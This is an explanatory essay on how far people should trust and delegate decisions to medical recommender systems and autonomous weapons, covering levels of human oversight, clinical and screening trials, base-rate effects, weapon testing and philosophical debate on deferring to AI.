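# How much epistemic authority and decision-making power to give medical recommender systems and autonomous weapons

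## What it means to give a machine authority

Medical recommender systems propose a diagnosis, a test or a treatment for a particular patient. *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979) describes an early one, MYCIN, which advised hospital physicians on drugs for bacterial infections. Autonomous weapons, once someone has activated them, select and attack targets without further human action. The two technologies have little in common, but both involve software in decisions on which a life may depend, and people now have to settle how much of those decisions the software should take over. The question is already a practical one in medicine, too. In January 2026 the US state of Utah began a pilot in which a program may "legally issue routine prescription refills", according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*.

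Giving authority to a medical recommender system or an autonomous weapon can mean treating its output as a reason to believe something, such as that a rash is an allergy or that a vehicle is a rocket launcher. It can also mean letting the output determine what happens next. The two are easy to confuse because people usually follow the advice of a machine they believe.

### Believing and letting decide

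A source has epistemic authority in a domain when others have good reason to defer to its judgement because it is better placed to know. To defer is to adopt a judgement because the source made it. *Doctor Knows Best* (Popowicz 2021) gives an example. Popowicz, a philosopher, had a spreading rash and suspected a new foam mattress. "Forget about the mattress," the dermatologist replied, and Popowicz dropped the idea. So far, the doctor had changed only what Popowicz believed. Which treatment to accept was a separate question, on which a patient has preferences and values that lie outside dermatology.

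Decision-making power is permission to settle what is done. As Moor put it, "To delegate decision making power is to delegate control." Moor argued that a common objection, that computers never make decisions because people merely use them to do so, confuses the power to decide with the ability to decide. Many people may have the ability to make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power, which comes from an election under the Constitution. The president is a decision maker even though voters use the president to make decisions, and people can give a computer power in the same way.

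The argument depends on computers being able to decide, which Moor also defended. In a narrow sense, to decide is just to arrive at a choice, as when someone picks a card for a conjuror. In a broad sense, it includes looking into the options and weighing them. Moor's example of the broad sense was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions and adjusted its scoring with experience until it beat a champion. Moor also thought that deciding does not require awareness, since a driver in heavy traffic makes many decisions while thinking about something else. A reader may doubt that a checkers program decides anything in the full human sense, but a program still controls the outcome if its output sends the prescription or launches the missile.

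A machine's ability, people's belief in its output and its power to decide are only loosely connected. Evidence of ability gives people a reason to believe the output, and nobody can create that reason by decree. But a legislature, hospital or army can give a machine power for good reasons, for bad ones or through inattention, so a machine can have power without any epistemic authority. Two friends who flip a coin over a restaurant bill, for example, let the result settle the matter without thinking it is evidence of who should pay. People also commonly believe a machine without letting it decide. A physician may be fully convinced by a program's reading of a scan and still leave the choice of surgery to the patient, who declines it. An officer may accept a machine's identification of a vehicle as an enemy launcher and hold fire because of the crowd beside it.

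In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger, makes the same distinction from experience. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon in the mountains of Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos believed them and authorized fire. It struck the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks that software able to combine the sensor feeds and flag contradictions might have changed the outcome, but objects to letting a machine "make the call, not just inform it". The story clearly shows that informing and deciding are separate jobs. It is weaker support for leaving the decision to humans, because Ramos had elite troops, air support and several sources that agreed, and still made the wrong decision.

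### A prescription and a vehicle

Two simple cases show where each kind of authority enters. The numbers in both are invented.

A patient who has taken the same blood-pressure drug for three years asks a program for another 90 days' supply. The program's *data* are the earlier prescription and the patient's answers about symptoms and other medicines. The data may also include the health record from the patient's usual clinic; the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) is about whether the state should make access to that record a condition of its pilot. The program uses the data to make an *estimate*, such as a 1 in 200 chance that renewing the drug unchanged would do harm. It then compares the estimate with a *decision threshold*, the probability at which the action changes. If the rule is to renew whenever the chance of harm is below 1 in 100, the *action*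 is to send the prescription to a pharmacy. Many programs would use a checklist and show no such number, but a checklist also separates patients who are safe enough to renew from the rest, so it has an implicit estimate and threshold.

People can make decisions at many points in this sequence. A physician chose the drug, and someone wrote the rule for which drugs and patients the program may handle. A physician may review every renewal before it goes out, or only the cases the program passes on, which in Utah include worrying symptoms and possible drug interactions (Medical Economics, 2026). The pharmacist may query the prescription, and the patient may decide not to take the drug.

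In the other case, a drone's camera picks up a vehicle on a road. The data are video, heat images, and perhaps radar and intercepted radio signals. The estimate is a 96 percent probability that the vehicle is an enemy rocket launcher. The threshold for a strike is 95 percent, and the action is launching a missile. Militaries use a targeting process that runs from finding a possible target, through identifying and approving it, to the strike. A commander can intervene early by limiting the kinds of target, the area and the hours. An officer can examine the image and approve or refuse the strike. An operator may be able to call off the missile in flight, if the radio link holds. After the strike, an analyst can inspect the damage.

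Epistemic authority concerns the estimate. When the software reports 96 percent, someone could check whether launchers really turn up 96 times in 100. The 95 percent threshold reflects how bad it would be to destroy a farmer's truck compared with letting a launcher escape, and skill at recognizing vehicles can't settle that. Even when the target is correctly identified, the law of war also forbids excessive harm to civilians nearby, which requires a separate judgement. So whoever sets the threshold and the conditions on the strike keeps part of the decision, even when software carries out everything that follows.

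### Grades of delegation

Between a program that displays a blood-pressure reading and a weapon that hunts alone there are intermediate arrangements. Four grades cover most of them.

| The machine | Renewing the prescription | Striking the vehicle | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
| informs | It displays the patient's history and flags a drug interaction | It labels the vehicle on a screen | human in the loop |
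| recommends | It drafts a renewal, which a physician signs or rejects | It proposes a strike, which an officer approves or refuses | human in the loop |
| acts unless stopped | The renewal goes out at six o'clock unless a physician blocks it | The weapon fires after a countdown unless an operator vetoes it | human on the loop |
| acts alone | The renewal goes out and staff see it later, if at all | The weapon searches an area and strikes what it finds | human out of the loop |

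The "loop" is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a person in the loop, the machine does not act until that person does something. A person on the loop watches the machine and can intervene. With everyone out of the loop, the machine needs no further human action once it is switched on.

The largest jump in the table is from recommending an action to acting unless stopped, because human inaction then allows the action instead of preventing it. If the physician is asleep, a prescription renewal that the system only recommends will wait, but one that needs no signature will go through. The same is true for a weapon when its operator's radio fails, with worse consequences.

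Computer ethicists distinguish between open-loop and closed-loop systems. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains, an open-loop system recommends a course of action that the user may reject, while a closed-loop system makes decisions and acts on them without human oversight. The same entry reports a refinement by the philosopher Arthur Kuflik, who distinguished the ability to override a computer case by case from the ability to override it through periodic review. A clinic might let software renew prescriptions alone for a month, then examine the results and withdraw the permission. No one checks each renewal, but people still control the arrangement. Periodic review suits harms that are rare, small or reversible, but it doesn't help people harmed before the review, such as a patient whom the software misjudged or a truck driver whom an autonomous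 weapon misidentified.

A machine's degree of authority depends more on how people arrange its use than on the machine itself. In the first phase of Utah's pilot, a licensed physician reviews every refill, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), so the program is a recommender. Without that review, the same software would act alone. The Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that an operator must make the final call on whether to engage. The drone therefore illustrates Moor's distinction, since it has the capacity to act alone but not the permission. A program can also in effect make decisions that are formally a physician's, as when the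 physician spends an hour signing two hundred renewals that the program drafted.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets" (choose and attack them) without further input from an operator. The definition includes operator-supervised weapons, which an operator can override. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

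States negotiating at the United Nations have worked towards a similar description. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, describes such a system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. One of the longer arguments was over the word "identify". *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, recounts that an earlier draft had only "select and engage" and that some delegations insisted on adding "identify". Opponents feared this would narrow the scope, because a weapon would have to perform one more function to fit the description. The chair later put the word back and added a clause to address this concern, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Under the clause, a weapon is not excluded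 merely because a human operator set the parameters of its targets.

Air defence is one reason the boundary remains in dispute. The US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome pick out incoming threats and fire at them, sometimes with only seconds to spare. People can switch such systems off, so a human is arguably on the loop. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) nonetheless classes them as out-of-the-loop systems, because a person's ability to monitor and react is so far below the machine's. Both labels are defensible, since the first describes the controls people have and the second describes what people could do with them in time. The Department of Defense counts supervised weapons as autonomous but exempts them from its special senior review when they defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack and target equipment, not people.

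The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" make matters worse because sources apply them inconsistently. *Warfare* classifies a self-aiming rifle as "on the loop" even though a human selects its target, whereas Just Security classifies weapons of that kind as "in the loop". Asking who selected the target is more useful than asking which term applies.

Even that question can be hard to answer for homing weapons. Some missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The Department treats these as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only the targets an operator selected. The classification therefore depends partly on what else is in the seeker's view. A harder example comes from Just Security. Reconnaissance spots a particular formation of tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it. By the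 time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that presumably belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether a human or the drones selected those targets. The Israeli Harpy, which has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s, is easier to classify. Its users choose a class of object and the drone finds a target in that class, and under the US directive a general class of targets does not count as a specific group.

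The chair of the UN group took the same view of classes in September 2026, shortly before the group adopted its final report. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said that specifying a category of targets does not exempt a weapon if the system itself chooses what to attack within that category, but that a particular formation identified by personnel is a different case. The chair added that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The American and UN approaches may therefore classify the same weapon differently. If an Altius could complete a mission alone but standing orders require an operator's approval, it looks semi-autonomous under the American test of intended use, but would seem to be an autonomous weapon that its owners have chosen to restrain under the test of capability.

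### Where medicine and war part ways

The two cases are alike up to the action but differ in whom it affects. The patient is the person the treatment is meant to help, can usually refuse it, and often requested it. The driver of the vehicle neither benefits from the action nor consents to it, and neither does anyone standing nearby. An argument that patients may hand a choice to a machine because the choice is theirs therefore does not apply to the people a weapon affects.

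Medicine also has better records of outcomes than warfare does. When a patient on a blood-pressure drug refills the prescription or is hospitalized with a stroke, the event can be recorded and later compared with the program's estimate. A strike tends to destroy the evidence about what it hit. The enemy may control the ground, witnesses may be dead or out of reach, and the attacker has reasons not to investigate thoroughly. Medical records have gaps too, especially when a patient moves between clinics, but a health service can use them to start estimating its error rate.

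Autonomous weapons face a more determined kind of deception than medical recommender systems do. A patient afraid of losing a prescription might hide a dizzy spell, and a program should allow for that, but a military opponent studies the software in order to defeat it. Ramos describes adversaries who camouflage themselves among rubble, wrecked cars and civilians, and the Department of Defense lists jamming, decoys and spoofing (feeding false signals to a sensor) among the causes of weapon failure. High blood pressure looks the same after a program learns to recognize it, but an army that loses launchers to a recognition system will start disguising them and may put up plywood ones, so last year's accuracy figure was measured against an enemy who no longer behaves that way.

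## How a machine's competence is shown

Moor described two kinds of evidence that a machine does its job well: the record of its decisions and the justifications it gives for them. How much each counts depends on how easily people can tell a right decision from a wrong one. Under *clear standards*, every decision can be shown to be correct or incorrect. If a bettor regularly picks winning horses, it hardly matters whether the bettor can explain how, and good explanations don't make up for regular losses. Under *fuzzy standards*, many decisions can't be scored that way. Nobody can count how many correct grades a professor has given, so anyone judging the grading has to look at the reasons for individual grades.

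A machine's track record is useful evidence of competence only if some fact settles whether its decisions were right and someone is in a position to learn that fact. Most decisions in medicine and war meet these conditions only in part. Whether a scan showed cancer usually becomes clear in time, but whether a frail patient should have had an operation may not. Whether a vehicle was a rocket launcher has a definite answer, but an army can build up a record only if someone inspects the wreck.

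### MYCIN and its judges

MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on antibiotics, worked under fairly fuzzy standards. Physicians often had to start treatment before a laboratory had identified the bacteria, and experts disagreed about the best drugs. The program used more than 200 rules, each linking a set of findings to a conclusion. It could display the rules behind its advice, so a physician could check the justification without knowing the program's overall record. Moor also cited a preliminary evaluation of its performance, in which experts found 75 percent of its recommended treatments acceptable.

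*The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter in the MYCIN team's book about the project, describes two early studies in which specialists gave the program approval ratings of about 75 percent. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how human physicians would have scored. The specialists also knew they were judging a computer and may have been stricter with it. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) therefore hid the source of the advice. They gave summaries of ten difficult meningitis cases to MYCIN and to eight people at Stanford, from a medical student to faculty specialists, and added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all hundred prescriptions without knowing that a computer had produced any of them.

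The specialists accepted 65 percent of MYCIN's prescriptions, compared with an average of 55.5 percent for the five faculty members and 30 percent for the student. MYCIN's drugs always covered the treatable germ, whereas two of the faculty members each missed one. The 65 percent is lower than the earlier 75 percent, but it is better evidence of competence because it can be compared with human scores. The standard was fuzzy, however. In one case, four evaluators chose penicillin, as MYCIN had, while the other four would have added a second drug and rated penicillin alone unacceptable.

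Even so, MYCIN never went into routine use. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the final chapter of the same book, reports that the team planned to try it on hospital wards but never did. The computers that could run it were too expensive, it covered too few infections, and physicians had to type answers to 50 or 60 questions when they could have phoned a specialist. The chapter also reports that the computer scientist John McCarthy mischievously told MYCIN that a culture from a male patient came from amniotic fluid, which surrounds a fetus, and the program accepted it. A system's *validated domain* is the kinds of cases and conditions in which people have tested it and shown that it works. MYCIN's good scores came from sensible summaries of meningitis cases, and the program had no reliable way to detect when an input fell outside that domain.

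### From test cases to patients

Much of the recent evidence on language models comes, as in the MYCIN study, from experts grading written answers. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues ran six experiments on OpenAI's o1 models in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), a preprint of a paper that *Science* published in 2026. The most realistic experiment used the records of 79 patients at a Boston emergency department. The model and two attending physicians each listed likely diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission, and two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them. At triage, when staff first sort patients by urgency, the model's list contained the right diagnosis or a very close one in 65.8 percent of cases, compared with 54.4 and 48.1 percent for the physicians. By admission, the figures were 79.7 percent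 for the model and 75.9 and 68.4 percent for the physicians.

One of the researchers, Adam Rodman, told reporters that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department", according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Staff had already collected those data, so the model did not have to examine or question anyone. The blogger allenlimd also points out, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, that the gap at admission is not statistically significant and that five of the six experiments compare the model with physicians whom other graders had scored in earlier studies. The difference in graders matters most for the largest gap, on five cases about managing patients, where the model's median score was 86 percent and that of physicians using conventional resources was 34 percent.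 In the emergency experiment, the same graders scored all the lists of diagnoses, so it is good evidence that a 2024 model could match or beat experienced physicians at naming diagnoses from a record. Models have improved since, but the tests often still use invented patients. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared eight physicians with systems including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on 150 simulated consultations, and called for studies that measure patient outcomes.

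In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues tested Google's AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text chat, on 100 real patients before their urgent-care appointments. A physician watched each interview, ready to interrupt, but none needed to. In 90 percent of cases, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, which the researchers took from the patient's chart eight weeks later. Graders who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as the clinicians' overall, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective.

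In that comparison, the clinicians received AMIE's transcript and list of diagnoses before the appointment, so their judgements were not independent of AMIE's. The study also excluded emergencies, known pregnancies, mental-health complaints and patients whose main language was not English, so it did not validate AMIE for those cases. AMIE's treatment plans stayed in the research files, so nobody knows whether patients would have done well on them.

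Care that experts rate more highly does not necessarily make patients healthier. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in Kenya to work with or without advice from a language model. Clinical officers deliver much of the country's primary care after a three-year diploma. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that expert reviewers approved the diagnosis or the treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high for officers with the model. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in that group and 2.0 percent in the other. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the model, with a margin of error from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The trial therefore did not establish a benefit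 to patients, but it did not show that the advice was useless either, since about 98 percent of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure, which left little to improve. The researchers estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in hospitalizations and deaths.

Even a measured outcome involves some human convention, since a panel of experts had to judge what counted as treatment failure in Kenya. Hummel (2026), in *Privilege Under Review*, accepts that interests and conventions help shape disease categories and risk thresholds, but argues that once people have settled on them, there is nothing mysterious about using AI to track them. Agreement can thus make a fuzzy standard clearer. The machine's record then shows how well it meets that standard, though people can still dispute whether it is the right one.

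Breast screening has a fairly clear standard for judging competence and a trial large enough to apply it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the main results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, software determined whether a scan needed one radiologist or two and helped them detect suspicious findings. The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not detect and physicians diagnosed before the next round or within two years. This rate is a good measure because a missed tumour tends to become apparent later, regardless of how the readers judged the scan.

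Women screened with AI support had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 per 1,000 without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a margin of error up to 1.18, which met the researchers' target of showing that AI support was at most 20 percent worse. The trial did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers, and it did not measure deaths. *Sensitivity*, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent. *Specificity*, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 percent in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports a 44 percent reduction in radiologists' reading work.

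MASAI tested Swedish radiologists working with software, so it provides less evidence about the software alone. It also tested only one version of the program, Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a screening model on Norwegian records. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had caught at screening, up from 87.1 percent, but both versions gave that score to about 45 percent of the interval cancers. An update can therefore make a program better at finding the tumours that radiologists already catch without making it better at finding the ones they miss.

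### Why most alarms can be false

Sensitivity and specificity do not tell a user how often an alarm is right. That also depends on the *base rate*, meaning how common true cases are among those the system examines. Suppose a program has 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, and 1 vehicle in 100 is a rocket launcher. Among 10,000 vehicles there are 100 launchers, and the program flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 9,900, which is 990. Only 90 of its 1,080 alarms are right, or about 8 percent. In general, with base rate *p*,

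share of alarms that are right = (*p* × sensitivity) / (*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)).

The same program gives very different results in different places:

| Launchers among the vehicles | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% |

The program would look excellent at identifying launchers on a test range where half the vehicles are launchers, but on an ordinary road, most of the vehicles it flagged would be trucks. Likewise, if a program reports a 96 percent probability that a vehicle is a launcher, that figure may be accurate for the mixture of vehicles engineers used to adjust the program, but far too high where launchers are rare.

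Cancer screening programs also have this problem. At the MASAI trial's sensitivity and specificity, with about 8 cancers per 1,000 women, roughly 3 in 10 women whom radiologists call back would have cancer. That is tolerable because these women get more tests before anyone operates. A second check would help with vehicles too. If another method, just as accurate but with unrelated errors, examined the 1,080 flagged vehicles, it would flag 81 launchers and 99 other vehicles, so 45 percent of its alarms would be right. Running the original program on the same images again would not help, because it would repeat its errors.

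### Errors in every copy

Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, expects people to demand many times more competence from an autonomous weapon than from a soldier in the same conditions, because an error could recur across hundreds or thousands of copies of its program. The number of copies doesn't justify that demand by itself. If 1,000 radiologists each miss a different 1 percent of cancers, and 1,000 copies of a program all miss the same 1 percent, both groups miss the same number.

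A second radiologist will often spot what the first one missed, but a second copy of the same diagnostic software won't, so patients whose tumours it misses will get a false all-clear at every clinic that uses it. In war, an enemy who finds a decoy that fools one drone can fool the whole fleet. Shared software also has an advantage, because engineers who discover an error can correct it in every copy, while a thousand radiologists have to learn the lesson separately. Whether this advantage outweighs the danger depends largely on how soon someone notices the error, and errors are much easier to notice in a screening program than on a battlefield.

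### Testing a weapon

Even when a strike leaves evidence, an army may never find out whether a person it killed was a combatant, because that fact can be hidden. Devitt mentions fighters who wear no uniform, travel with a child, conceal their weapons or feed false information into intelligence networks. If analysts mislabel such people in the test data, a program that repeats the analysts' mistakes will look accurate. No one knows what share of the people a weapon will encounter are fighters (the base rate), and that share may change from one village or week to the next.

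Engineers can test a weapon in simulation, then on a range, then in exercises where soldiers play the enemy. Under the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, testing should be realistic and include opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. But these soldiers can try only the tricks they think of, and a real opponent has months to find others. Smoke, rubble, unfamiliar vehicles or jammed communications can also put the weapon in conditions it wasn't validated for, even when no one is trying to deceive it.

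New weapons also face a legal review. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether it can distinguish combatants from civilians, and whether its users can control its effects. An autonomous weapon's software does some of the distinguishing that a soldier with a rifle would do, so reviewers have to examine how well it does this. Devitt thinks that requires testing its behaviour in many simulated situations.

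Devitt's chapter is about what such tests should look for, and it starts from a traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief. In one example, a soldier concludes that a man is a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is treating him. The man is a civilian, but the organization also treats fighters, so the soldier was right by luck. In another, a tank's data feed indicates that civilians are walking past a target. The enemy has faked the feed, but civilians happen to be there. A test that only counted correct answers would count both judgements as successes. Devitt draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that knowledge must track the facts, so that the belief would have been different had the facts been different. Testers could apply this idea by removing the civilians, leaving the fake feed running, and checking whether the system's output changes.

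Devitt also proposes that a weapon use different standards for different actions. For navigation and other low-risk tasks, it could act on degrees of belief, updating probabilities as evidence arrives. For a lethal strike, it would need something closer to knowledge, meaning a correct identification that results from demonstrated skill, as when an archer hits the target through ability rather than a lucky gust. A drone left with only its camera after an enemy cut its communications might have to abandon the mission, because it would have lost the independent checks that justified its identifications. This rule is sensible and designers could build it, but testers can show that a strike decision came from skill only in cases where they know who the target was.

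### Failures too rare to test

Some decisions are so rare, and mistakes in them so serious, that it may be impossible to get a track record for a machine that makes them. Thompson (1985), in *Empowering Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, gives the example of a computer that launches nuclear missiles on warning of an attack. No one can stage a realistic trial of it. A simulation is likely to omit whatever the specification omitted, because the people who write the simulation describe the world in the same categories as the people who specified the system. A thermostat is safe to leave alone because its decision almost always depends only on temperature. But in 1960 a US early-warning radar that was working to specification raised an alert after picking up echoes from the rising moon, because the specification was inadequate.

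The example bears on Devitt's claim that the Phalanx naval gun's targeting criteria are safe because only offensive weapons could meet them. The gun checks whether an object is closing on the ship, can manoeuvre to hit it and is flying within a certain range of speeds. Devitt's claim may be nearly true, but it depends on the designers having thought of everything else that might fly towards a ship.

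Even when trials are possible, showing that failures are rare takes many of them. If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Three thousand clean trials support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000. Supporting a claim of fewer than 1 in a million takes three million clean trials, all of them similar to real use.

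Thompson's argument doesn't support his broad conclusion that nobody should ever let special-purpose systems act alone in any matter of consequence. In breast screening, errors are common enough to count, each one affects a single patient, and researchers can test a system on real patients while radiologists supervise. Nor does the argument clearly favour people in the nuclear case, since no officer has a record of recognizing real nuclear attacks either, and Thompson doubted that any system, human or machine, could reasonably make that decision in eight minutes. People do have a general ability to notice that something unexpected matters, such as the moon. Language models are much less specialized than the systems of 1985 and may have some of this ability, but as Thompson pointed out, a capacity for coping with the unexpected is almost by definition hard to test. His objection therefore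 still holds for rare catastrophes, and its natural conclusion is that no one should set up a decision that has to be right the first time with no chance to check.

### When nobody can see how it works

Modern systems mostly learn from data, and even their developers often can't say why a system gave a particular answer. A common objection is that people shouldn't trust such an opaque system, or "black box", with a life. The MYCIN team found some support for this in a survey of physicians, who said they would need explanations before accepting a program's advice. Physicians would be responsible for the treatment and might have to defend it in court.

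Moor replied that if a machine performs well enough, we are justified in having confidence in it without examining how it works inside. People judge other people this way, without knowing how their brains work. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, gives the example of aspirin, which physicians prescribed for decades before anyone understood how it relieved pain, because they had evidence that it did. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, similarly argue that confidence in a system's results can come from the reliability of the process that produces them. Devitt applies the same idea, known as *reliabilism*, to weapons.

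This reply is convincing for breast screening. A health service would have a hard time justifying to patients why it chose a program it understood over one that missed fewer cancers in a large trial. Inspecting a program's inner workings is still useful because, as Moor noted, a program that performs well in general may contain hidden bugs. But the reply assumes a good record from relevant cases, which autonomous weapons lack. An army that doesn't know whom its earlier strikes killed can't answer worries about a black box by citing proven reliability.

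Moor suggested that where standards are fuzzy, a machine could show its competence by explaining its decisions. MYCIN's explanations were informative because they displayed the rules the program had applied. A language model's explanation, by contrast, is more text generated by the same model. In the o1 experiments, graders scored written clinical reasoning on a ten-point scale and gave the model full marks on 78 of 80 answers, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians. These scores are evidence that the model writes excellent justifications, which a physician can check against the patient's chart, but not that the justifications describe how it reached its diagnoses. The scores therefore can't show whether the model would make the same mistake on the next patient.

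## When a person should believe the machine over their own judgement

A machine can have a better record than the person using it and still be wrong in a particular case. When the two disagree, the person can adopt the machine's answer and set their own reasoning aside, or weigh that answer with their other evidence. Philosophers developed both positions about trusting human experts before anyone applied them to software.

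### Replacing one's own reasons

The idea of setting one's own reasons aside comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who was writing about authority over what people do. Suppose two neighbours ask an arbitrator to settle a dispute about a fence, and the arbitrator hears both sides and rules. If one neighbour then weighs the ruling against the arguments they made at the hearing, they count those arguments twice, since the ruling already reflects them, and the arbitration settles nothing. Raz held that the ruling should replace the neighbours' own reasons, and called this *preemption*. People have grounds to accept an authority in this way when they would act on good reasons more often by following it than by deciding for themselves.

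In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski extended the account to belief. She argued that if a layperson judges, after honest reflection, that an expert is more likely than they are to reach the truth, they should adopt the expert's belief rather than rely on their own reasons.

The main support for this view is what Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls the track-record argument. Suppose a physician answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80 percent of the time and a program does so 90 percent of the time. A physician who always adopts the program's answer will be right 90 percent of the time. If the two make their errors independently, they will disagree in 26 percent of cases. A physician who sticks to their own answer in half of those cases, without being able to tell when the program is wrong, will be right only 85 percent of the time. The argument assumes that the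 physician lacks this ability, and much of the dispute about preemption is about whether people have it.

### Whether software can be an authority

The philosopher Rico Hauswald argued in 2025 that some AI systems are *artificial epistemic authorities*. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) reconstructs his argument as a response to a conflict. On the standard view, an authority knows or understands far more than a novice. Language models have no beliefs, so they neither know nor understand anything, yet people relate to them much as novices relate to experts. Hauswald responds by changing the standard view, rather than by denying that the models are authorities or crediting them with beliefs. On his account, people defer to a system when they take its outputs as signs of the truth that are strong enough to justify adopting the beliefs they suggest. This is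 reasonable if the outputs are reliably related to the truth.

*Experts or Authorities?* (Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, 2024) rejects this approach and denies that accuracy can give a system genuine expertise, because an expert must be able to recognize that something is true, appreciate why it matters and act on it. That may be a good account of expertise, but it matters less for deciding what to believe. A parent should believe a thermometer over a hand on the child's forehead, even though the thermometer understands nothing.

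Mizrahi's own objection is that language models are "bullshit machines", which produce statements without concern for whether they are true. But testers can measure how often a model's answers are true, whatever process produced them, as the graders in the Boston emergency-department experiment did. Mizrahi also objects that a model can't take responsibility for its answers. That is a serious problem for a hospital, but it doesn't make the answers less likely to be true.

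### Lange's case against preemption

Lange accepts that some systems could be authorities but argues that people shouldn't let a system's judgement preempt (that is, replace) their own reasons. Critics had already raised several objections to preemption by human experts, and Lange thinks these objections are more serious for AI.

One objection to deferring to the machine is that an expert can miss something the layperson knows, such as an allergy that isn't in the chart. Users of an opaque system can't see which facts it considered, and its general success may lead them to assume that it considered the ones they know. Defenders of preemption, the view that an expert's judgement should replace one's own, have a good reply. If a program gave the right answer in 90 percent of realistic tests, that figure already includes cases in which it lacked a relevant fact. Users therefore have reason to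 override it when they know of a particular fact it lacked, such as a patient's allergy, but not merely because it might lack one.

Preemption can also trap people who trust the wrong authority. A cult member who replaces their own reasons with the leader's can no longer notice the leader's mistakes. Lange argues that mistakes are harder to detect in machines than in people because machines show no hesitation or self-doubt. This is true when a program reports 99 percent for a case unlike any in its training data, since it gives no outward sign of trouble. But the general claim is too sweeping, because many medical programs report a probability with each answer, and testers can check those probabilities against outcomes, which few people do with a physician's tone of voice.

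Finally, someone who discards their own reasons and accepts a machine's conclusion may get no explanation in return, whereas a human expert can usually give at least a partial one. Lange describes a doctor who adopts a program's diagnosis without knowing which features of the case it weighted most heavily, and who then depends on the program without understanding the patient's condition. This lack of understanding needn't make the diagnosis less accurate, but it matters most when the case changes, because a doctor who never knew why the program reported a clot will struggle to judge whether a new symptom counts against one.

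### Deferring with exceptions

Lange's alternative is a *total evidence view*, on which a machine's output is a weighty reason that people should combine with their own. In practice, Lange proposes that a user withhold or reconsider deference in any of four conditions:

- The question lies outside the system's validated domain.
- Evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
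- A comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

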